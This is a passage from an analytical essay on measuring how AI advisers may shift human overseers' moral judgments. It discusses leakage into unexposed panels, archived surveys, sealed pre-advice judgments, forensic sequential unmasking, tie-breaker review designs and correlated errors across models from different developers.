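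The podcast studies also can't separate second-hand exposure from direct exposure. People who talk about science and technology are among the most likely to use chatbots, and neither study recorded which speakers did. In sports podcasts, where speakers may use chatbots less, Yakura and colleagues found "delve" slightly below its predicted level. In their simulated network, a word favoured by one very well-connected speaker can reach people who never had contact with that speaker, but the simulation assumes that people copy each other.

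Later events suggest that people can also reject an AI habit once they recognise it. After newspapers and social media made "delve" famous as a sign of AI writing, its use in science podcasts fell to 15 percent below the predicted level. OpenAI's newer models also used the word less, which may have contributed to the fall. A moral emphasis is harder to recognise because no single word gives it away. If chatbots gave slightly too much weight to patients' autonomy, a colleague who repeated their arguments would sound like any other thoughtful colleague. Even the verbal signs may fade. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, says that AI's word patterns will become harder to distinguish as the models mature.

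Chess may be a closer parallel to ethics than vocabulary is, because AI has spread ideas in chess as well as words. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites chess as a practice where AI has changed the thinking behind the moves. A player who has never used a chess program can learn that thinking from opponents who have. But players adopt a program's ideas partly because those ideas help win games, and moral ideas have no similar test.

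There is also reason to doubt that second-hand influence is already large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it is more effective than what people write. It also notes that getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it. This is reassuring about deliberate campaigns, but people can also spread AI arguments informally at no cost, as when a nurse repeats a chatbot's argument at lunch.

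Whether AI influence fades or grows depends on how much of it survives each retelling. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which each round of communication multiplies an AI-generated distortion by a factor α. After five rounds, about 3 percent of the distortion remains if α is 0.5, but it grows to about two and a half times its original size if α is 1.2. Nobody knows the value of α for moral opinions, and it probably differs between a dry point about consent and a striking story about a dying child.

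### Whether human forecasters took on AI's errors

One study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), directly tested whether AI's errors are spreading to a group of human judges. It used data from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events and later find out whether they were right. Its three parts test whether AI models share errors, whether the human forecasters' estimates moved towards the models', and whether the forecasters' pattern of mistakes came to resemble that of the models.

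For the first part, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). These errors had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three models. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

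The correlation of 0.77 exaggerates how much of their reasoning the models share, because some of it comes from how the errors are calculated. On each question, every model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so two forecasters who independently gave numbers close to 50 percent on every question would make nearly identical errors. The models do share a bias, since all three overestimated the chance that the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

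The second part bears most directly on second-hand influence. Spiro found 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release and compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20 that chance would rarely produce. But both the crowd and the models tended to be on the side of the truth, and news arriving in those three months would have moved the crowd that way without any AI. Spiro therefore used a regression that separates two pulls on the crowd:

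crowd's shift = constant + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The first coefficient means that the crowd closed about 6 percent of the gap between its earlier forecast and the truth. The second means that, apart from this movement, the crowd moved up by about half a point if the models' forecast was 20 points higher than the crowd's. This effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The crowd's forecasts hadn't become more alike either.

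The study does not show that the forecasters resisted AI, because it had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect it reliably, but the study's margin of error implies about 1,300. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073. At the top of that range, the crowd would close 7.3 percent of the remaining gap every three months, or about 60 percent of the original gap in three years.

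The timing is a bigger weakness. The second reading came as early as two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people could have relied on it for long. The three models whose pull Spiro measured did not exist yet, so forecasters could not have consulted them. The test could therefore detect only errors that ChatGPT's first version shared with those models.

Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to mislead. The crowd had a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. The crowd's forecast is a median that gives recent entries more weight, so a few people copying a chatbot would hardly change it. Ethics committee members never receive scores that could show they judge better than the adviser, so they have less reason to trust their own judgment over its advice.

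The last part compared how far the crowd and the models overestimated or underestimated on average in each of five subjects, including health and technology. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average errors correlated strongly with the models' across the five subjects, at 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. On technology questions, the crowd had overestimated by an average of 25 points, the same as the models, but afterwards it underestimated by 8. Forecasters who knew AI well may have learned to correct for its optimism. But only 60 questions fell in the later period, including six on health, and chance could easily explain the change.

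Spiro's interpretation of the earlier resemblance is that the models probably learned their errors from text by people who already made them. If the same is true of moral errors, an unexposed panel may agree with an AI because both learned from the same culture. In that case, their agreement would not show that AI has influenced the panel or that the AI is right.

Spiro could separate AI's influence from ordinary learning only because every question had an outcome. Without the outcomes, the raw correlation of 0.20 would have looked like evidence that AI was changing human forecasts. A researcher who finds that the public's moral views have moved towards a chatbot's has only a raw correlation, with no outcomes to check it against.

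### What leakage does to measured drift

Second-hand influence makes a panel understate drift, and a short formula shows by how much. Suppose that AI changes the overseers' approval by A points and that other events change both groups by B points. If the panel absorbs a share s of AI's influence second-hand, its approval changes by B + sA. Subtracting this from the overseers' change, B + A, gives

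measured drift = (1 − s) × true drift

To recover the true drift, organisers would divide the measured drift by 1 − s. In the hospital chain's example, the measured drift was 9 points. If s is 0.4, the true drift is 9 / 0.6, or 15 points.

| Share the panel absorbs (s) | True drift if the reading is 9 | Reading if the true drift is 15 | Panel size needed, compared with no leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
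| 0 | 9 points | 15 points | 1 × |
| 0.2 | 11.3 points | 12 points | 1.6 × |
| 0.4 | 15 points | 9 points | 2.8 × |
| 0.6 | 22.5 points | 6 points | 6.3 × |
| 0.8 | 45 points | 3 points | 25 × |
| 1 | unknown | 0 points | no size is enough |

The last row is the most dangerous for an institution that takes its readings at face value, because a reading of zero could also mean that the AI had no influence. Covert AI use by panel members enters the formula in the same way.

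The reading can even fall while AI's influence grows. Suppose the true drift is 10 points in the first year and the panel absorbs a tenth of it, giving a reading of 9. Five years later the true drift has doubled to 20, but the panel now absorbs 60 percent of it, so the reading is 8, which the hospitals might mistake for a slight improvement.

Organisers can sometimes use their own data to set an upper limit on s. In the hospital example, if s is 0.4 and the true drift is 15 points, second-hand influence accounts for all 6 points of the panel's change. A higher s would require other events to have lowered approval at the same time. If organisers are confident that the only relevant news was a scandal that raised approval, they can conclude that s is below 0.4 and the true drift is less than 15 points.

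The value of s also depends on the adviser. If a hospital chain's private adviser has a leaning that no public chatbot shares, its influence can reach the panel only through hospital staff, and s will be low as long as organisers recruit people with no connection to the hospitals. If the adviser runs on the same model as a popular chatbot, panel members may pick up the same leaning from their relatives, newspapers and doctors. An unexposed panel is therefore better at detecting a bias peculiar to one adviser than a bias common to all advisers.

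Measuring s directly is harder. Organisers could ask members how many people close to them use AI and check whether the views of those with more such contacts changed more. But people with many AI-using friends also tend to be younger and differ in other ways that affect their views. A sudden change in the AI would give better evidence. Parikh and colleagues point out that researchers can treat a change in a platform's safety filters as a natural experiment. For example, if a new version of a popular chatbot reversed its advice on hiding diagnoses, and the panel's views began to shift the same way a few months later, second-hand influence would be a likely cause. The size and speed of the shift would give a rough value for s on that question.

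The formula assumes that AI pushes the panel and the overseers in the same direction. But panel members who dislike AI may move away from a view because they associate it with chatbots, as speakers seem to have moved away from the word "delve". In that case s is negative and the reading is larger than the true drift. If s is −0.2, a true drift of 7.5 points would produce a reading of 9.

### Judgments recorded before 2022

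AI advice can't alter an answer that someone gave in 2015, so that answer fully meets the definition of an independent judgment, which can't be guaranteed for any living person's judgment. Yakura and colleagues relied on older texts for this reason when they measured which words ChatGPT uses more often than people do. Their samples of human writing came from before its release and included emails from the energy company Enron and student essays from 2012.

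Large collections of moral judgments survive from the same period. Americans have answered questions on topics such as sex, abortion and the death penalty in the General Social Survey since 1972. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, measures how justifiable people in dozens of countries consider acts such as euthanasia and cheating on taxes. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Court rulings, newspapers and ethics committee minutes record reasons as well as verdicts.

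An old survey can stand in for a missing panel of people unexposed to AI only if people's views would have stayed the same without AI, so its value depends on how fast opinion ordinarily changes. If opinion on a question changes by v points a year, an old answer will be off by d points after about d/v years. The General Social Survey gives some of these yearly rates.

| Question in the General Social Survey | Approximate change | Points per year | Years until the error reaches 5 points |
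|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" | 13% in 1990 to 58% in 2018 | 1.6 | 3 |
| A doctor may end an incurable patient's life on request | 60% in 1977 to 70% in 2018 | 0.24 | 20 |
| Extramarital sex is "always wrong" | 70% in 1973 to 75% in 2018 | 0.11 | 45 |

An answer from 2021 about same-sex relations could be off by 8 points in 2026, about as much as the hospital chain's total measured drift. An answer from the same year about extramarital sex would probably be off by less than a point. But these rates are averages over decades, which can hide large shifts in opinion that later reversed. The share who called extramarital sex always wrong, for example, rose to about 80 percent in the 2000s before falling again.

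Trends in moral opinion can break for reasons unrelated to AI, so researchers who compare today's answers with a projection of the old trend can't assume that AI caused any gap they find. Gallup, a polling company, found that the share of Americans who consider gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2023, after rising for two decades. This left a large gap between the 2023 figure and the earlier trend within months of ChatGPT's release. Few people would attribute the fall to chatbots, and a panel questioned in both years would probably have shown it too.

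Party politics can change opinion faster still. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the American government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, according to Pew Research Center, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 percent. Among all adults it rose by only 5 points. Opinion on moral questions may change in the same way if they become party issues, though confidence in a government isn't itself a moral judgment. An archive that reports only national averages would hide most of the change.

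AI could also slow moral change. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that as people spend more of their social lives with AI, they may feel less pressure from one another to revise their norms, and a society's values could freeze. A comparison with an archive would then show no change, which researchers could mistake for a lack of AI influence. If approval of a practice stayed flat for five years but would have risen by 8 points without AI, the effect of AI would be −8 points.

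Archived respondents may also be a poor match for the overseers they are compared with. The General Social Survey samples the public, while an ethics committee consists largely of doctors, nurses and chaplains, who may have differed from the public long before AI. The Moral Machine's respondents were online volunteers, who were disproportionately young, male and educated. The best archive for the hospital committee is its own minutes from before the adviser arrived. If the committee recorded its reasoning in forty cases about overriding families, its present members could judge the same cases without seeing the old verdicts. Any differences would still reflect changes in membership, law and medicine as well as the adviser's influence, but the old and new judges would have held the same job.

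An AI adviser can't change what people said in 2015, but its developers may have trained it on archives from that time, a problem that panels don't have. An AI that reproduces the Moral Machine's results may have learned them from the published paper, so its agreement with the data wouldn't show that it can judge new cases as people would. A hospital committee's unpublished minutes are safer, provided that the hospital doesn't upload them to the adviser. AI used to search or summarise old texts may also bias the evidence through what it selects, even though the texts themselves are unchanged.

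Researchers can keep using archives on questions where opinion moves slowly, such as whether a doctor may accept gifts from a drug company, and rely on panels where it moves fast. If opinion moved 0.24 points a year, a record from 2021 would be off by about 1 point in 2026, while a panel that absorbed 40 percent of a 15-point drift would understate that drift by 6 points. If opinion moved 1.6 points a year, the record would be off by 8 points, and the panel would be slightly more accurate.

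Archives can't help with a moral question that nobody asked in time. For example, an unconscious patient's family might want doctors to follow a chatbot trained on the patient's old messages. Surveys from before 2022 and a committee's old minutes don't cover this case. Researchers could look for principles in older cases about living wills and relatives' testimony, but deciding which principle applies is a new moral judgment, made by someone who may already have asked an AI. A partial remedy is to collect judgments early, as the Moral Machine did for self-driving cars before they were common. Institutions can do the same for dilemmas they expect to face in 2030, but the longer they wait, the more exposure to AI their respondents will have had.

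## Judgments recorded before consulting AI

Institutions can keep adding to an archive after AI arrives if people write down their judgments before they see the AI's answers. These precommitted judgments cost less than a panel because they come from overseers who have to judge the cases anyway. But an overseer who has used an AI adviser for two years brings whatever she has absorbed from it to every new case.

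Some institutions show people the AI's judgment first. Prison officials in Catalonia, for example, see a rating from RisCanvi, an automated system that estimates whether an inmate will reoffend, and then confirm or change it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), officials disagree with the rating only 3.2 percent of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Because the officials don't write down their own view first, nobody can tell how often they agree with the system and how often they defer to it.

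### Writing, sealing and revising

Suppose a family asks the hospital not to tell a patient that she is dying, and the ethics committee must advise her doctors. Each member writes a few lines before the committee discusses the case, since the first person to speak can sway the rest. Members record whether the doctors should tell her, why, and how confident they are. They can also note what would change their minds, such as learning that the patient once said she would not want to know.

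The members then date their entries and seal them in an envelope, or save them on a server where they can't alter them. They read the adviser's answer only after that. A member who changes her mind leaves the first entry as it is and adds a second, which records her new view and whether a new fact, a new argument or simply the adviser's disagreement prompted the change.

The members also need to read a version of the case that no AI has prepared. If the AI adviser summarized the patient's file, it may have left out some of the family's reasons, and the entries will not show what the members would have thought without AI.

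Psychologists use almost the same sequence to study advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from one or several AIs, participants made a prediction about a person and rated their confidence in it. They then read the AI's prediction and explanation, and predicted again. The researchers compared the two answers to measure the advice's influence. A hospital could compare its members' entries to measure how much the AI influenced them.

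Recording a judgment before consulting AI may improve the decision by making people think before they see a recommendation. It also leaves evidence of what they thought without help on that case. That evidence remains even if the decision doesn't improve, as when someone drops a sound judgment as soon as they read the AI's answer.

### The precedent in forensic science

Forensic laboratories adopted a similar rule after some mistakes. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning had played a part. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's clear print can start to see that print's features in a blurred mark from the crime scene. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because of this finding. In this approach,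 examiners record the features of the crime scene mark before they look at the suspect's print.

In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner analyses the mark from the crime scene and records her findings before seeing the suspect's print. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that covers other kinds of evidence. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before looking at the suspect's handwriting. The expert then receives any further information in order, starting with the most objective, most relevant and least biasing items.

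There is good evidence that such information biases experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had judged before, this time believing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments, and the researchers could detect the changes only because they had a record of those judgments. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies of confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

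Some of the information that can bias examiners now comes from computers. Fingerprint databases return a list of possible matches, each with a score. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a system in which examiners see the database's prints only after they finish analysing the mark. The organisation that runs it is also considering hiding the scores and shuffling the list, because a high score can influence the comparison.

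Critics of these rules argue that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls this objection persistent and answers it with a mathematical model by Bill Thompson. In the model, irrelevant context leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

The critics would have a better case in ethics. A confession is irrelevant to whether two prints look alike, but an AI's argument may well be relevant to whether doctors should tell a patient the truth. The argument is then like the suspect's print, which the examiner needs to see, but only after she has analysed the mark. The forensic precedent therefore supports delaying the AI's answer but not withholding it permanently.

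### What happens when people see the AI's answer

Agudo and colleagues tested the order of judgment and advice in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the statements. One group judged each case and then saw the AI's rating, which they could confirm or change. The other group saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment once the rating was off the screen.

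In the third case, 66.2 percent of the people who judged first reached the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen the wrong rating. But after the people who judged first saw the rating, only 43.2 percent of them gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2 percent at the same step.

Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 ended with the right answer and only 10 with the AI's. The other 32 must have chosen the only remaining option, a "medium" probability of guilt. An ethics committee might similarly soften a clear "no" to "in some circumstances".

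The second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100, produced the same pattern. Judgments recorded before seeing the AI's rating were more accurate. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen the rating. But recording a judgment first barely improved the decisions people made with the rating on the screen. Of those who had judged first, 31.3 percent were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5 percent of the other group.

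Other experiments, including the one by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found more encouraging effects on decisions. In a study by Green and Chen (2019), which Agudo and colleagues also cite, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Those who made a prediction both before and after seeing an algorithm's were the most accurate. The effect on decisions seems to depend on the task, but the benefit to the record is more straightforward, because an answer people haven't seen can't influence what they write.

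None of these tasks involved a moral decision. Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?*, tested moral decisions that people had already made. In its fourth study, 356 people faced two trolley problems, a choice about helping a neighbour and a choice about giving to a homeless man. They made each choice, read two sentences of advice attributed to ChatGPT or to an earlier participant, and then used a slider to show how likely they were to choose the same way again.

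People switched sides in 36 of 275 cases (13.1 percent) when advice attributed to ChatGPT opposed their first choice, and in 16.7 percent of cases when the opposing advice was attributed to a person. This difference was not significant. Across both advisers, the direction of the advice made much more difference than its attributed source.

| First choice | Opposing advice | Switched |
|---|---|---|
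| Push the man off the footbridge | Don't push | 32.3% |
| Don't push | Push | 4.9% |
| Divert the trolley | Don't divert | 13.5% |
| Don't divert | Divert | 13.2% |
| Don't help the neighbour | Help | 35.4% |
| Help the neighbour | Don't help | 11.3% |
| Don't give to the homeless man | Give | 24.6% |
| Give | Don't give | 10.0% |

Wolff concludes that advice works best when it steers people back towards accepted norms. That may be right, but people who made an unpopular choice may also have been less sure of it from the start, and Wolff didn't ask how confident they were. Nobody answered twice without advice, so some of those who switched might have done so anyway.

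Like the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, the study still shows that advice can change a choice people have already made.

### The tie-breaker design

Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should judge first, an AI should give a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee should settle any disagreement. The tie-breaker design, called the "hybrid confirmation tree", is a simple version of this. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides the case without AI advice.

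Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this design with the usual one, in which an AI advises and a person decides. They reanalysed 10 datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they paired people who had judged it without AI and calculated the decision the tie-breaker design would have produced.

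The tie-breaker design was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points. It needed a second person in 22 percent of cases in its easiest dataset, on book reviews, and in 49 percent of cases in the dataset on fake hotel reviews.

The tie-breaker design usually kept this advantage when the AI explained its answers to the people it advised. In 16 further comparisons with such explanations, the design was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people working alone judged correctly only 51.1 percent of the time, so having one of them break a tie was little better than chance.

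When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker design was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice, a weakness that matters more for oversight than for ordinary decisions. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, and more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. On those averages, the two would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 53 percent of the time. That is only a rough guide, since the tie-breaker design still did better on news headlines, where ChatGPT was right in 52 percent of cases.

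To explain these results, Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Who settled the disagreement | Sided with the AI when it was right | Sided with the AI when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 20% | 14 points |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 53% | 18 points |

People who saw advice they disagreed with usually kept their own answer. They rejected 80 percent of the wrong advice, but also about two-thirds of the good advice. The tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI far more often, which helps when the AI is right three times out of four. The small differences in the last column show that neither group was good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The tie-breakers confirmed more than half of the AI's disputed errors, probably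 because many of the cases that misled the AI were also hard for people.

Berger and colleagues show that, on average, it is better to give a disagreement to someone new than to let the first person settle it. Their results do not show that it is better to judge before seeing advice than after, because in six of the 10 datasets the people who received AI advice had already judged the same cases without it. The researchers calculated the tie-breakers' decisions from existing data, but a real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might guess which of them had said what.

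The tie-breaker's accuracy matters a great deal. People in the least accurate third did 17 points better with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third than with AI advice. With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, people at every level did 1 to 3 points worse than with AI advice.

Two months earlier, in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) had compared the design with a majority vote of three people. Across six datasets, the design was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. Their mathematical analysis also showed that the design can't be more accurate than both the majority vote and the AI alone if people's answers correlate strongly with the AI's as well as with each other's. Years of using the same AI adviser could create such correlations.

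### When earlier advice has shaped the first judgment

A worked example shows how much damage this could do. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has a right answer, that each person finds it with probability h = 0.70 and the AI with probability a = 0.77, and that their errors are independent. The accuracy of the tie-breaker design is then

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the person. In the third, the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tie-breaker sides with the AI. The sum is 0.539 + 0.113 + 0.162, or about 81 percent, compared with 77 percent for the AI alone. The design catches an AI error only if both people are right, which happens in 0.70 × 0.70, or 49 percent, of the cases where the AI is wrong.

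Now suppose that two years of advice have led each person to give the AI's answer in 30 percent of cases, without having seen it, and to judge independently in the rest. When the AI is right, each person is right with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79. When the AI is wrong, each person is right with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The overall accuracy is then

0.77 × (0.79 + 0.21 × 0.79) + 0.23 × 0.49² ≈ 0.79

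and the design catches only 0.49², or 24 percent, of the AI's errors.

| How often each person repeats the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | AI errors caught | Cases needing a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 81.3% | 49% | 39% |
| 10% of the time | 80.5% | 40% | 35% |
| 30% | 79.1% | 24% | 27% |
| 50% | 78.1% | 12% | 20% |
| Always | 77.0% | 0% | 0% |

At 30 percent, overall accuracy has fallen by only about 2 points, but the share of errors caught has halved. An institution could easily mistake this for progress, because its people and its AI agree more often and it pays for fewer second reviews. Each person has also become slightly more accurate, at 72 percent instead of 70, because the AI they imitate is right more often than they are.

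The example also optimistically assumes that a tie-breaker who has never used the AI rejects 70 percent of its errors. The tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' data rejected only 47 percent. At that rate, the design would catch about 33 percent of errors even without any earlier influence from the AI.

The adviser may also influence its overseers mainly in one area. If both people repeat the AI's answer in the same 30 percent of cases, the design catches 34 percent of the AI's errors overall but none in those cases. For example, an adviser that gave too much weight to patients' autonomy might have shaped its overseers' views on every case about hidden diagnoses and on little else. The committee would then miss every error on that subject, even though the overall figure would look better.

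Recording a judgment first therefore protects one decision from one piece of advice. It can't undo the effect of earlier advice, which may persist even after a break from the AI. Choosing the tie-breaker from an unexposed panel would help more. If the first person repeats the AI's answer 30 percent of the time but the tie-breaker never does, the design catches 0.49 × 0.70, or 34 percent, of errors instead of 24 percent.

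For the same reason, the entries that overseers write before an adviser arrives are the most valuable. Comparing them with later entries on similar cases can show whether the overseers' first judgments are moving towards the adviser's. In the example, the two agree in 61 percent of cases at the start and 73 percent two years later. Drift could explain the rise, but the overseers may also have learned from colleagues, or the developer may have updated the adviser to suit the hospital.

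### Moral questions without an agreed answer

The accuracy figures don't apply to moral questions, which have no answer key. An institution can still seal the recorded judgments and count disagreements and revisions. Wolff could measure how often people changed their minds about the footbridge dilemma without deciding whether pushing the man was wrong.

People's attachment to their first answers probably carries over too. In Wolff's study, participants kept their choice in about 87 percent of the cases where AI advice opposed it. Without an outcome to check judgments against, a committee can't tell from how often its members change their answers whether they listen to the adviser too much or too little.

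The rule that agreement settles a case is harder to defend in ethics than in diagnosis. Two judges who separately reach the same diagnosis are probably right, if each is usually right and they don't tend to make the same errors. A committee member and an AI may agree on a moral question because the AI learned from text by people like her, or because she has spent two years reading its advice. The tie-breaker design would close such a case without anyone else reviewing it.

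A hospital could guard against this by sending a random tenth of the agreed cases to a second person. With the 30 percent influence in the example, that would add about 7 reviews per 100 cases. The second person would ideally come from outside the committee, since a colleague with the same adviser may miss the same things.

A two-to-one vote is also a crude way to settle a moral disagreement. The third judgment might come from someone with unusual views, and the committee can't use a record of past accuracy to choose a good tie-breaker. It could instead treat a disagreement between a sealed entry and the AI as a reason to discuss the case, and ask the second person for written reasons as well as a verdict.

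The hospital can still check the factual part of each entry against outcomes. A member might write that the patient will find out within a week whatever the doctors do, or that the family will stop trusting the hospital if the doctors tell her. If members keep such predictions separate from their moral reasons, the hospital can check after a year whether their predictions or the adviser's were more accurate.

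The reasons people give for their revisions may help separate learning from deference. The member who learned from the adviser's point about settling affairs could record that argument in her log, whereas her colleague could write only that the adviser disagreed with him. But people often don't notice when AI advice has influenced them, and a member who deferred can copy out the adviser's argument as if it had persuaded him. The logs are therefore better evidence that someone changed their mind than of why they did.

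### Time, attachment and empty entries

If each member of a nine-person committee spends ten minutes per case recording a judgment, the committee will spend 150 hours on 100 cases a year. Asking for entries in a random fifth of cases would cut this to 30 hours, and members still couldn't bias the record by choosing which cases to include. Urgent cases are a problem either way, because the committee may have only minutes to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed.

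The tie-breaker design requires a second reviewer whenever the person and the AI disagree. At the disagreement rates in Berger and colleagues' datasets, 100 cases would need 22 to 49 extra judgments, but no one seems to have measured how often people and AI disagree in real ethics consultations. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for breaking ties. That works well for dermatologists with a known error rate, but an ethics committee would probably have to choose by seniority, and its most senior members may have used the AI adviser for as long as everyone else.

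Writing an answer down may also make people reluctant to give it up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides some evidence from 206 trials in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's. Someone with a 50 percent chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have about a 37 percent chance at 4 and a 25 percent chance at 5. The analysis controlled for whether each answer was correct, so confident people weren't keeping their answers only because they were right more often. But it was small and exploratory, and because everyone had given an answer first, it can't show whether recording an answer made people more reluctant to change it.

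Attachment to a first judgment makes decisions worse when the AI is right and better when it is wrong. It is also the most likely reason that people in Berger and colleagues' data resisted so much bad advice. An institution that mainly wants good decisions should make revision easy, for instance by keeping first entries private so that nobody has to back down in front of colleagues. It can tolerate more stubbornness if it mainly wants to catch the AI's mistakes.

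Perfunctory entries are harder to deal with. A busy member who knows the adviser's answer is a minute away may write "approve, routine case", or write whatever she expects the adviser to recommend so that she won't have to explain a revision later. The hospital would then have a record of judgments that appear independent but involved very little thought. No one seems to have studied how quickly the entries get worse once the procedure becomes routine.

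A few precautions would probably help. The hospital could hold back the adviser's answer until the next day, so that members have less reason to rush. The chair could pick a few entries at random and ask the members who wrote them to defend them before anyone has seen the answer. Managers should not count agreement with the adviser for or against anyone, because members would soon learn to write the entries their managers wanted. Members should write their entries in the meeting room with their phones put away, because at home they could ask a chatbot first, as members of an unexposed panel can.

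## Advisers chosen from different developers

Overseers who will use AI anyway can consult more than one system. If the hospital committee puts each case to models from several companies, no single company's leanings influence every answer, and disagreements between the models show which cases need more thought. This is the easiest of the four measures to adopt, because nobody has to give up AI or record a judgment first. How well it works depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

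Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) gave an early formal argument against relying on one system in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate ranking from a single vendor. If both use the vendor's ranking, the second firm to hire gets the vendor's second choice, with no new assessment of the applicants. Under some conditions, the two hires are worse overall than if each firm had used its own ranking. The theorem doesn't apply directly to ethics committees, since they don't compete for applicants, but they face a similar choice because the value of a second opinion depends on both its accuracy and how it differs from the first.

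As an invented example, suppose the committee's main adviser gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong, and the committee can add one of two other advisers.

| | Adviser B | Adviser C |
|---|---|---|
| Its own errors in 100 cases | 12 | 18 |
| Errors it shares with the main adviser | 12 | 6 |
| Disagreements with the main adviser | 8 | 26 |
| Main adviser's errors exposed | 8 | 14 |

Adviser C is less accurate than B and raises 12 false alarms, but it exposes 14 of the main adviser's 20 errors. A hospital choosing on accuracy alone would buy B, which exposes only 8. Neither adviser exposes the errors it shares with the main adviser.

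### Why rival companies may build similar advisers

Developers train their models largely on the same public text, so the models can inherit the same gaps and prejudices. Most then train them on people's ratings of answers. If the guidelines for raters all reward helpful, polite and cautious answers, models that started out different may become more alike. Models also learn from each other's output, either because a developer trains one to imitate another or because AI-written text has spread across the web.

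Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate errors caused by chance in the training process from errors caused by the data. Retraining on the same data can remove only the first kind. In their example, a small group of qualified applicants may be missing from the training data. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group. In a sample of 3,000, the chance falls to 5 percent.

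Commercial models learn from far more text than this, but that text still contains little of some people's reasoning. In some communities, relatives customarily hear a diagnosis before the patient does. If few people have written down why, five advisers could all treat a family's request to be told first as simple dishonesty.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice exam results from two public rankings of AI models, Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (349 models, 12,032 questions). Any two good models agree on many right answers, so they counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

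| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Added if both models come from one company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Added if both have the same basic architecture | not measured | 7.6 points |
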